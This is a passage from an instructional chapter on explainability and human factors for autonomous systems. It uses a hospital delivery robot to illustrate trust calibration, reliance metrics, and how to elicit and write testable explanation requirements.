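# Explainability and human factors for engineers of autonomous systems: designing and testing explanations in practice

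## What it means for an autonomous system to explain itself

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, warehouse robots and software agents. Software agents are programs that pursue a goal by calling other software, reading the results and choosing the next step, and most now run on a large language model. Explainability is the degree to which an autonomous system can give the people concerned explanations they can understand and use. Engineers who work on it draw on computer science, for methods of finding out why a program behaved as it did, and on human factors, the discipline that studies how people perceive, decide and act with technology and uses the findings to design and test systems.

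The definition of an autonomous system is a matter of convention. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard on transparency, includes any system that can itself make decisions in response to some input, including chatbots and loan recommenders as well as robots. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) covers only robots whose software can decide without human intervention. For anyone designing explanations, though, whether a system advises or acts matters more than whether it counts as autonomous.

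### When a system acts instead of advising

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes projects on both sides of that boundary. DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments, takes in vital signs and reported symptoms and suggests diagnoses, tests and referrals. A clinician makes the final judgement, so they can consider an explanation before anything happens to the patient and ignore the suggestion if the explanation is unconvincing. Another project concerns a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land on its own, without anyone reviewing that decision first.

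A hospital delivery robot can serve as an invented example of a system that acts. It carries medicines, blood samples and linen between wards, navigates the corridors on its own, and sometimes stops in the middle of one. Ten of these robots work in the building. A single remote operator watches all ten on a map and through a camera on each robot, and can send any of them onward, reroute it or hold it. A stop looks the same from the corridor whether a bed is in the way, somebody is standing too close, reflections from a wet floor are interfering with the sensors, or the robot can no longer determine its position.

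An explanation of a system like this has to cover a sequence of steps. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write an ordinary prediction as $y = f(x)$, with one input, one output and an explanation that connects them. An agent instead produces a trajectory, a chain of steps $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. At step $t$ the agent is in internal state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and then observes $o_t$. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. Suppose the robot misreads a half-open fire door as a wall at 10:02, plans a new route, and at 10:09 stops behind a linen trolley in a passage it would not otherwise have entered. The explanation "Trolley ahead" would be true but would explain very little, because it leaves out the error that sent the robot into that passage.

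Chaduvula and colleagues tested how this affects familiar methods. Scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output gave stable rankings on a classification task. On runs of language-model agents, the same kind of score could identify which broad behaviours were associated with success on average, but not reliably which constraint an agent had broken in a particular failed run. Reading the execution log worked better. A language model given only the log, not the outcome, labelled the faults in each run. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. The exact figures call for some caution because they rest on a model's judgements, but the fault is the same as in the fire-door story, where an early error carried through to later steps.

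The person's role changes too. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI in military and similar operations, describes operators who are "on the loop", overseeing processes too fast or too full of data to manage by hand. Nobody expects these operators to step in before an error happens. They can only switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on.

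That limits what an explanation can achieve. If the robot knocks over a visitor, even the best explanation comes too late to help the visitor, though it may prevent the next collision. Even when an explanation arrives in time, the operator also has nine other robots to attend to. The National Academies committee holds that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations under high workload, and Luckcuck and colleagues suggest giving less detail in an emergency, when explaining takes up time needed to avert the danger.

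### Explanation, explainability, transparency, interpretability

An explanation is information that a person receives about what a system did, is doing or will do, and why. The National Academies committee uses the word more narrowly, mostly for reasons given after a decision or action. The wider sense is more useful to an engineer because people also ask about things that have not happened. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine an inspector asking why a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store can't go to a certain waypoint. In their design, the control software tests the instruction in a dry run and reports that the waypoint is closer to a waste drum than the rules allow.

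Whether a system is explainable depends on the audience. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. The same robot can therefore be explainable to the technician who repairs it but not to a visitor.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's state, reasoning, plans and limits, whether or not anyone asked for it. A light that shows the robot is about to turn left counts, and so does a published list of the floors it cannot handle. Interpretability concerns the inside of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going beyond a model's outputs to work out what the model has learned and what causes its behaviour. Finding the internal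 features of the robot's vision network that respond to glare on a wet floor would be interpretability work, but it would not explain a late delivery to the nurse waiting for it.

Official documents do not always follow these distinctions. ISO/IEC concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use explainability as the umbrella term, while Farrell and colleagues write that there are still no universally accepted definitions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, assigns "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability, and both "why" and what an output means to its user to interpretability. Interpretability in this sense is very different from the study of a network's internals. An engineer who finds the word "interpretable" in a contract should look for the contract's own definition before choosing a method.

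Suppose the hospital opens the robots' complete logs to everybody, including every sensor reading, every route the planner considered and every motor command, but nobody can follow them. The robots are transparent if transparency only means that information is available. They are not transparent by the definition in Winfield and colleagues, which requires information in a form meaningful to the person who receives it, though they list the question of whether a log is enough among the difficulties of drafting the standard. The robots have very little explainability, because the people concerned cannot understand or use the logs. Nor do the logs make the robots more interpretable, because a record of what went into a neural network and what came out does not show how the network got from one to the other.

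Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, observe that software agents' step-by-step records are often too long and complex to inspect, particularly for non-technical users. They built a program that converts a record into a structured report and then into a short narrative. Every statement in the report that the agent met a requirement must cite a place in the record. Human and language-model raters judged these narratives more faithful and more complete than the ones a language model wrote when simply asked to explain the record. The program does not use the internals of the agent's model, so a system can become more explainable without becoming more interpretable. The narrative covers what the agent did and what evidence it had, but not the computation behind each choice.

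Showing users a system's whole chain of reasoning has a mixed record, even when the reasoning is readable. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained its conclusions with a trace of the rules it had applied. The National Academies committee credits such traces with improving trust and insight but finds them unsatisfactory because they rest on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. It borrows the word "soliloquies" for the extreme form, which reproduces an entire thought process. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) argues more generally that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, since even a small decision tree is readable only to someone with the relevant technical and domain knowledge.

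Raw logs are still useful because someone will eventually want to check a system's explanation against them. Any explanation that a system generates is an interpretation of events, and Winfield and colleagues warn that it can introduce bias or error.

### Mental models and situation awareness

In human factors, a mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. A porter who has watched the robots stop for passing beds and then move on may conclude that a stopped robot always restarts within a minute. This model works until a robot stops because it has lost its position. The porter expects it to restart and walks past, leaving a blood sample in the corridor for half an hour.

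Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the current situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in these three parts in 1988, and each can fail separately. The remote operator may not notice that robot 7 has stopped. Or the operator may notice but assume the robot is waiting for a lift, when it is stuck with an antibiotic on board. Or the operator may understand that but not foresee that the patient's next dose will be late. A louder alarm would help only in the first case. A fair amount of evidence supports the concept. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance.

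A mental model is fairly stable and can grow over weeks, while awareness of ten moving robots goes out of date in seconds. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley says that displays of what the system is doing now and will do next support situation awareness, while explanations, which mainly cover what the system has already done, build mental models. Some researchers cited by the National Academies committee would instead move the information from live displays into training, briefings and debriefings, because they think operators under pressure have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system. If a system keeps learning, the porter's mental model of it can become wrong overnight. The committee expects such systems to increase the need for both live displays and explanations.

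### Who needs the explanations

The remote operator needs to know which of the ten robots requires attention and what to do about it. A passenger in a driverless car has more at stake and usually less control, and may only want to know whether the car has detected the cyclist ahead. The hospital robot carries no passengers, so the nearest equivalent is the nurse waiting for a delivery. Bystanders never chose to deal with the system. A visitor on crutches who meets the robot in a corridor has read no manual and wants to know whether it is about to move.

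Winfield and colleagues consider warning lights and sounds enough to show what a fictional hospital cleaning robot is doing. They decide against a function that answers "why" questions because the robot needs only a few behaviours. The delivery robot is a harder case because, although it may also have few behaviours, it can stop for several reasons that call for different responses.

A maintainer has to find the faulty part and can use detail that would overwhelm other people, such as which sensor is faulty, when the fault began, and which software update it followed. A novice, by contrast, may need an explanation of something that every engineer finds obvious. A certifier decides whether a system is safe to put into service and looks for evidence of how the developers tested it. In demanding cases, that evidence extends to the source code and the origin of the training data. The inspector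 questioning the nuclear rover has a similar job.

An accident investigator must reconstruct the events around the robot and, ideally, the decisions inside it, so Winfield and colleagues regard an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder as essential. Lawyers and expert witnesses then rely on the investigator's findings. These interests can conflict with others. For example, corridor video that helps an investigator also shows patients, which can intrude on their privacy.

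The engineers of the hospital robot therefore have three questions to answer. The first is what the robot should explain, given that the operator, the visitor and the investigator ask different things at different times. The second is how to tell whether an explanation works. An explanation works if it reports the real cause, people understand it, and it leaves them with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the robot is in the current conditions. The third is who on the team can do this work, given that the person who wrote the route planner may never have watched a nurse try to get a stopped robot moving.

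## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will do what is needed in a situation of risk. This condenses the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much later work takes its terms. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as how capable the hospital's delivery robot is of getting a blood sample to the laboratory, whatever the operator thinks of it.

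The three need separate names because an engineer can change one without changing the others. For example, a friendlier casing may raise trust in the robot without changing how well its route planner works.

### How trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. Suppose the remote operator has watched robot 4 misjudge glass doors and no longer trusts its routes past them. Robot 4 now proposes such a route while robot 7 is stuck outside a lift and a ward is on the phone. The operator has no time to check the route and lets robot 4 go, relying on it without trusting it.

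Trust without reliance is just as common. An operator who trusts the route planner may still steer by hand for the last ten metres because switching the planner on takes longer than driving. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse case, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

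Some researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses this definition. Lee and See classify willingness as an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude. They worry that defining trust as an intention would confuse its effects with those of workload and self-confidence.

People's attitudes towards automation are only loosely linked to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who are generally readier to trust machines can even be better at catching their failures. In one experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale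 of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. A hospital that asks its operators whether they trust the robots will therefore learn how they feel, but not much about whether they would stop a robot from taking a bad route.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The idea that trust should match what a machine can do comes from research on industrial automation. In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) credit a 1987 paper by Muir with the notion that calibrated trust corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) later named the ways people's use of automation goes wrong.

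Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which become more common when designers forget how rare the real event is. Suppose a robot loses its position once in 1,000 trips, and its alarm also goes off by mistake on 1% of the others. The operator gets about ten false alarms for every real one and may well stop checking.

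Designers and managers commit abuse of automation when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. An example would be assigning one person to watch ten robots because ten fit on the screen.

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the robot chooses well 95% of the time in ordinary corridors and 60% of the time near glass doors, but the operator trusts it about equally in both places, resolution is poor. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions or modes, so an operator can trust the robot's navigation but not its way of calling lifts. Temporal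 specificity means that trust follows changes in capability over time, such as those caused by low sun coming through the glass at four in the afternoon.

More trust is therefore not a design goal in itself. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) applies this point to robots. It recommends showing people who overtrust a robot the conditions under which it may fail, and demonstrating the robot's abilities to people who undertrust it.

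### A hundred route choices

For a system that acts, two ratios describe how well somebody relies on it:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong actions accepted}}{\text{all wrong actions}}\qquad\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right actions refused}}{\text{all right actions}}$$

Of 100 route choices by the delivery robot, 80 are in ordinary corridors, where it gets 76 right and 4 wrong. The other 20 are near glass doors, where it gets 12 right and 8 wrong. Overall, it is right 88% of the time.

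One operator knows only the 88% figure and accepts 88% of the choices at random. On average, this operator accepts 88% of the 12 errors, or about 10.6. A colleague accepts every choice in ordinary corridors and takes over near every glass door. The colleague accepts only 4 errors but also refuses 12 correct choices. Because the colleague intervenes 20 times and the first operator only 12, the table also includes an operator who intervenes 20 times at random.

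| | Accepts 88% at random | Accepts 80% at random | Takes over only near glass doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted (of 12) | 10.6 | 9.6 | 4 |
| Right choices refused (of 88) | 10.6 | 17.6 | 12 |
| Over-reliance | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Under-reliance | 12% | 20% | 14% |

Extra interventions alone achieve very little, removing one accepted error while adding seven needless refusals. The improvement comes from intervening where the errors are.

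The bottom two rows can also be added together as a quick check. If someone accepts at a fixed rate regardless of the case, their over-reliance and under-reliance add up to 100%. A total well below that, such as the glass-door operator's 47%, is evidence that the person can tell good choices from bad ones. The random accepter's trust matches the robot's average perfectly but is useless for deciding about any particular route. In Lee and See's terms, it has calibration but not resolution, the ability to tell cases apart. An engineer who wants trust to guide decisions needs both.

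Whether this helps the hospital depends on what happens after a refusal. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the yes-or-no case, where refusing a right answer always produces a wrong one. If a person accepts a share $A$ of recommendations from a system with accuracy $R$, and cannot tell right from wrong, the expected accuracy of the final decisions is

$$A R + (1-A)(1-R).$$

When both values are 0.88, the result is 78.9%, nine points worse than leaving the system alone. Even the glass-door operator would reach only 84% under the same rule, because the robot is still right more than half the time near glass.

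Routes leave more room for error, since there is usually another good one. Near glass doors the robot gets 60% right, so taking over helps if the operator does better than that. An operator who steers correctly 85% of the time would get 17 of those 20 routes right instead of 12, raising the total to 93. One who is right 50% of the time would lower it to 86. People therefore need to know where they do better than the system, as well as where the system is weak.

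### Measures that disagree

The two ratios leave out what a person would have decided alone. Someone who accepts a correct recommendation may have judged it well, or may simply have had the same idea already. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people for a decision, then showing the advice, then asking again. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is correct. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people give up their own error for correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) how often they hold on to a correct decision against wrong advice:

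$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{first wrong, advice right, final right}}{\text{first wrong, advice right}}\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{first right, advice wrong, final right}}{\text{first right, advice wrong}}$$

A perfect judge would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues had people spot fake hotel reviews with the help of unexplained AI advice. The participants resisted bad advice fairly well, keeping their initial answer in 72% of the cases where it was right and the AI was wrong (RSR), but they switched to the AI's answer in only 30% of the cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right (RAIR).

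Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively. Ten judged only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, which the review calls the traditional view. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, judging whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

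These views can classify the same event differently. If a person and an AI make the same mistake and the person sticks with it, this is over-reliance in the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view. Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

The most common metric in the review was decision accuracy, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, 10 measured RAIR, 9 measured RSR and 8 measured under-reliance. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither rate shows whether people were right to follow the AI.

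Measures of over-reliance can share a name but use different formulas. The review's appendix counts the correct first decisions that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, then divides by all cases of initial disagreement. Suppose a test operator chooses each of the 100 routes before seeing the robot's choice. The robot is wrong on 12 routes. The operator makes the same mistake on 4 of them and starts out right on the other 8, but switches to the robot's choice on 4 of those 8. On the 88 routes where the robot is right, the operator starts out wrong on 20. The ratio for acting systems is 67%, because the operator accepted 8 of the robot's 12 wrong choices. Counting only the wrong choices where the operator started out right gives 4 of 8, or 50%. The appendix formula gives 14%, because the operator switched from right to wrong in 4 of the 28 initial disagreements.

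Other definitions diverge further:

- Schoeffer and colleagues suggest comparing overall rates, so that a person over-relies by accepting more often than the system is right. By that standard the random accepter at 88% relies to exactly the right degree, and the glass-door operator under-relies.
- *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) counts trust as miscalibrated when a person misses an error yet reports high trust or agreement. An operator who distrusts a good robot would never show up in that figure.

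Combined scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% of the time with explanations, 40.0% without).

For a robot that acts, the plain ratios are usually the better choice. RAIR and RSR can only be calculated if the supervisor has made a decision in advance, and a supervisor watching ten robots rarely has. Schoeffer and colleagues add that asking for one may anchor people to their first guess. The plain ratios also have a weakness here. An operator accepts an action by doing nothing, so the log looks the same whether the operator considered the route and approved it or was looking at another robot. An engineer who reports over-reliance should therefore give the formula and the raw counts, report results for glass doors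 and ordinary corridors separately, and find out whether the operator was looking.

### Errors that nobody could have caught

The glass-door operator still accepts four errors, but it would be unfair to call that bad judgement. If nothing on the screen distinguishes those four from the 76 good choices in ordinary corridors, accepting all 80 is the best available policy. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If all of a system's errors were random, the sensible policy would be to reject everything from a system that is worse than the person on average and accept everything, including the errors, from one that is better, so zero over-reliance would be an unreachable target.

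Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the usual case-by-case definition more formally in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that it does not separate two difficulties: knowing how often the AI is right in general, and judging from the information at hand whether to follow it this time. They instead start with the score that an ideally rational decision-maker would get with the same information. They then divide a real person's shortfall from that score into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

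Guo and colleagues measure reliance only over cases where the person and the AI disagree. If we ignore that restriction, their method fits the hundred routes well. We again assume that the operator steers correctly 85% of the time everywhere. The best policy is to take over only near glass doors, which yields 93 good routes. An operator who accepts 88% of the robot's choices at random gets 87.6, slightly fewer than the robot gets alone. A rational operator who had to accept 88 choices would accept the 80 ordinary ones and 8 near glass, and would get 91. The random accepter falls 5.4 routes short of the best policy, losing 2.0 by accepting too often and 3.4 by accepting in the wrong places.

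The split matters because the remedies differ. Guo and colleagues suggest that wrong beliefs about overall accuracy may call for accuracy figures, while failures to discriminate may call for better displays or stronger incentives to look closely. Telling the random accepter again that the robot is right 88% of the time would not reduce the larger loss, which comes from failing to discriminate.

### A match by luck

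Suppose a new operator assumes that the robots are right about nine times in ten because the lifts at a previous workplace were. The guess is almost exactly correct. The operator's trust is calibrated by the definition in Kraus et al., which requires only that trust correspond to capability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from the automation literature, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. The operator's trust doesn't meet that standard because it came from experience with the lifts.

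The stricter standard is the better one to build for, because a lucky match between trust and accuracy lasts only until conditions change. If the hospital refurbishes a wing and 40 routes in 100 now pass glass doors instead of 20, the robot's overall accuracy falls from 88% to 81%. The lucky operator still assumes the robot is right nine times in ten. The colleague who takes over near glass doors doesn't need to learn the new average, because the robot is still less accurate there than elsewhere.

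Trust can also change while the system stays the same. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. A single measurement can't show whether trust matches the system's trustworthiness only by chance, so the usual test is to vary how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance changes accordingly.

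Comparing trust with trustworthiness also requires a common scale, which is hard to find. Nobody can say whether a score of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire is too much trust in a robot that is right 88% of the time. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for calibrating trust while a system runs. Its software classified every session as under-trust before the user and the system had interacted, because of the way it measured trust and trustworthiness. Reliance avoids part of this problem because an engineer can count accepted errors and actual errors in the same units.

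### When errors differ in cost

The formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance give every error the same weight. Suppose that 11 of the robot's 12 errors each cause a two-minute detour, and the twelfth leaves blood for an urgent transfusion behind a locked door. An operator who catches eight detours but misses the delivery error has an over-reliance of 33%. An operator who catches only the delivery error has an over-reliance of 92%, despite catching the most serious error. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs instead of counts partly for this reason.

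*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) found a related gap in language models deciding how much to trust a partner. In all 36 pairs of test scenarios, three models changed or kept their choices as the evidence about the partner warranted. But they picked the best action in both scenarios in a pair only 86% to 97% of the time. In one kind of scenario, models responded to a partner's record in the right direction but chose more protection than the risk justified.

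For the robot, the trade-off fits in one line. Let $q$ be the chance that a route choice is wrong, $L$ the cost of letting a wrong one through, and $c$ the cost of taking over. If the operator who takes over always finds a good route, taking over is worthwhile when

$$qL > c.$$

Near glass doors, $q$ is 8 in 20, or 0.4. In ordinary corridors, it is 4 in 80, or 0.05. Suppose a takeover takes one minute of the operator's attention away from the other nine robots. Taking over near glass doors is then worthwhile if an error does more harm than losing 2.5 minutes of attention, while in ordinary corridors the threshold is 20 minutes. Between those values, the operator should take over only near glass doors. If the robot is carrying linen, an error may do so little harm that the operator should never take over. The same operator, with the same opinion of the robot, should steer it the whole way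 when it is carrying blood for a transfusion.

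## Finding out which explanations are needed and writing testable requirements

An explanation need is a question that a particular person must have answered in order to do a particular task with the system. For example, an operator who should steer by hand whenever the robot carries urgent blood needs to know, at the right moment, what the cargo is. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, trace the need more broadly to a lack of understanding. The narrower definition is more useful to an engineer because many gaps in understanding are harmless. A visitor, for instance, can walk past the robot without knowing how it calls a lift.

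### Starting from the decision

Task analysis means breaking a job into steps and decisions and working out what the person has to know at each one. In the hospital, it could start with the reasons a robot stops and what the operator should do about each.

| Why the robot has stopped | What the operator should do | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A bed is in the way | Usually nothing | That the robot will restart by itself |
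| Somebody is standing too close | Usually nothing | That the robot will restart by itself |
| Reflections from a wet floor | Reroute it | Which stretch of corridor to avoid |
| It has lost its position | Send a porter | Where to send the porter, and how urgent the delivery is |

The operator would respond in the same way to the bed and the person, so they don't need to know which one caused the stop. A robot with twenty causes of stopping may need only three or four messages for the operator, because the number of messages depends on how many different things the operator might do. The visitor on crutches needs a separate analysis because they have to decide whether to walk round the robot.

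A table like this is guesswork until somebody has watched people do the work. In the cleaning-robot example of Winfield and colleagues, the company begins by visiting hospitals and care homes to talk to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. An observer on the wards might see nurses shove a stopped robot aside because they can't wait for the operator, and might notice that the shove makes it lose its position. An interview with the operator probably wouldn't reveal this, because the operator sees only that the robot is lost.

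Incident records help with events too rare for an observer to catch. If the robots lose their position mostly at three in the morning, the log of calls to the operator will show it. Complaints and help-desk questions also help, but they need some interpreting. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) had four requirements engineers turn 58 reviews of the Spotify app into requirements, and had ChatGPT 3.5 do the same. Eight other engineers, who did not know which were which, generally preferred the human versions, particularly for relevance and correctness. A current model might well do better than ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old. But neither a person nor a model can recover a fact that the complaint leaves out, such as which lift the robot was blocking.

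### Why almost everybody says yes

Asking people whether they would like the robot to explain its stops gives very weak evidence that they need the explanation, because most will say yes. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, describe a "why-not mentality", in which people agree because they see no negative consequences. They also mention hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say about an imagined situation and what they do in a real one.

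People answering a question about one robot and one stop don't usually picture how much time reading explanations will take later. If each of the ten robots stops 12 times an hour and the operator takes five seconds to read each explanation, the operator will spend ten minutes of every hour reading, mostly about beds that have already moved.

Researchers have tried to use biometric data instead of questions to detect when people need an explanation, but Obaidi and colleagues report that such data do not yet predict this reliably. Asking people about scenarios is more practical. Luckcuck and colleagues describe earlier work in which they presented 16 people with scenarios from safety-critical nuclear environments and asked them what information they wanted. They also cite a study on ethical requirements that used short fictional cases instead of direct questions to make people less inclined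 to give the answer that sounds best.

In the hospital, an engineer could freeze a recording at the moment robot 7 stops outside a lift and ask the operator, "What do you do now?" If the operator picks the right action from the map and camera alone, no explanation is needed. If the operator answers, "That depends on whether it's going to move", the explanation should cover whether the robot will move. A confident wrong answer also shows that an explanation is needed. For example, a porter who believes that every stopped robot restarts within a minute needs an explanation, even though they would turn one down.

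### Interviews, surveys and focus groups compared

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi and colleagues compared interviews, focus groups and a survey as ways of collecting explanation needs for the web-based personnel management software of a large German IT consulting company. Some of the interviewees and one of the two focus groups worked from the start with a taxonomy, a checklist of kinds of need such as system behaviour, interaction and privacy. The other interviewees, the other focus group and the survey respondents first described their needs freely and saw the taxonomy afterwards. The table gives the results for those who saw the taxonomy afterwards.

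| Method | Participants | Distinct needs | Per participant | Per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Online survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Interviews were the most efficient method. The survey found the most needs, but over a fifth of its answers repeated others, and only 188 of the 895 people who started the questionnaire gave usable responses. The person-hours cover only the sessions and the time spent filling in the questionnaire, and exclude sorting the 471 survey answers afterwards.

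Introducing the taxonomy late also helped. Nine interviewees who saw it late produced 133 distinct needs, while nine who had it from the start produced 105. The interviews with the late introduction ran about four minutes longer on average, which may explain part of the difference, and with nine people in each group, a couple of talkative ones could explain more. Still, the advice to let people talk first and show them the taxonomy later is easy to follow.

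The methods overlapped surprisingly little. Of the 133 needs from the interviews, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. This is a good reason to use more than one method, as Obaidi and colleagues recommend, but it also suggests that none of the methods came close to finding every need. The count of distinct needs also depends on how they were classified. A single engineer did most of that work, and nobody measured whether a second engineer would have separated the needs in the same way.

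Counting needs also gives them all equal weight, so a confusing label counts as much as a stranded antibiotic. For the robot, a sensible start would be to interview operators, porters and nurses, then run a short survey to find out how common each problem is. How often a need comes up can help engineers decide where to begin. One need in the company survey came up 17 times.

### What went wrong at Daimler Truck

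After explanation needs are collected, somebody has to write them down as requirements and check those requirements. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, July 2026) reports early findings from a study that followed this process at the truck manufacturer Daimler Truck. ("RE" is requirements engineering, the work of finding out, recording and checking what a system must do.) Eight practitioners worked on explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a side-collision assistant for trucks. They thought aloud as they applied three established techniques at each of three steps, and the researchers recorded where they got stuck.

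| Step | Technique | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews | People meant different things by "explanation" and had no shared terms |
| | Brainstorming | A few people dominated, and talk drifted to familiar matters such as performance |
| | Task analysis | Participants could not tell where in the workflow explanations belonged |
| Specification | Structured natural language | Requirements overlapped, varied in abstraction and were hard to test |
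| | Use case diagrams | The diagrams had no good way to show a concern that cuts across functions, and lacked acceptance criteria |
| | Softgoal graphs, which map how goals help or hinder each other | The graphs were hard to manage without a settled picture of the system |
| Validation | Structured user feedback | Requirements were too vague to measure |
| | Walkthroughs | Requirements lacked detail, were hard to trace and did not cover all stakeholders |
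| | Compliance checks | Legal terms were ambiguous, and transparency conflicted with confidentiality |

Each entry is based on the experience of two or three people. All eight participants were engineers or researchers, not truck drivers, so the elicitation step could only produce what they thought drivers want to know. The study also did not compare explanation requirements with an ordinary requirement, such as one for braking distance, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to explanations.

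The most convincing finding is that problems accumulated from one step to the next. The same requirements document went through all three steps, so Habiba and colleagues could trace vagueness from the elicitation sessions into the specifications and then into validation. By then, participants were often discussing whether a sentence was clear when they should have been asking whether the explanation would help anyone understand the system.

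The participants had trouble with task analysis, the method recommended above. They seem to have started with explainability as an abstract goal and then looked for somewhere in the workflow to put it. It may be easier to start from a decision the driver has to make, because that decision already has a place in the workflow. The Daimler Truck study does not test this.

### From a wish to a requirement

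The requirement "The robot shall explain its stops" is too vague, because a robot could satisfy it by displaying "Stopped for safety reasons" at every stop. A testable requirement must specify who needs the explanation, in what situation, which question it answers, what it contains, by when it must arrive, in what form, and how to tell whether it has worked. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) gives a similar list but omits the question and the deadline.

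**Who.** This requirement is for the remote operator, not for the visitor or the investigator.

The task analysis singles out the situation in which a robot has lost its position. The robot needs a porter, but on the map it looks like any other stopped robot. The operator is also watching nine other robots.

The operator needs to know whether the robot will restart by itself and, if it won't, what to do. The reason it stopped matters here only if it changes the answer.

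**Content.** The operator can act on four facts: that the robot needs a porter because it has lost its position, where it last had a confirmed position, what it is carrying, and when the delivery is due.

**Deadline.** A number such as "within ten seconds" should come from the task. Suppose the most urgent deliveries can tolerate a delay of five minutes, or 300 seconds, and a porter needs up to 240 seconds to reach the robot. That leaves 60. The robot spends up to 20 seconds trying to recover its position, and the operator may need 30 seconds to notice the message, read it and act. The message therefore has at most

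$$300-240-20-30=10\ \text{seconds}$$

to appear once the robot has given up.

The explanation appears as text next to the robot's symbol on the map, with a tone, because the operator may be looking through another robot's camera.

**Acceptance criterion.** The requirement needs a test of the machine and a test with people, because a message can arrive on time and still confuse everyone. The complete requirement might read:

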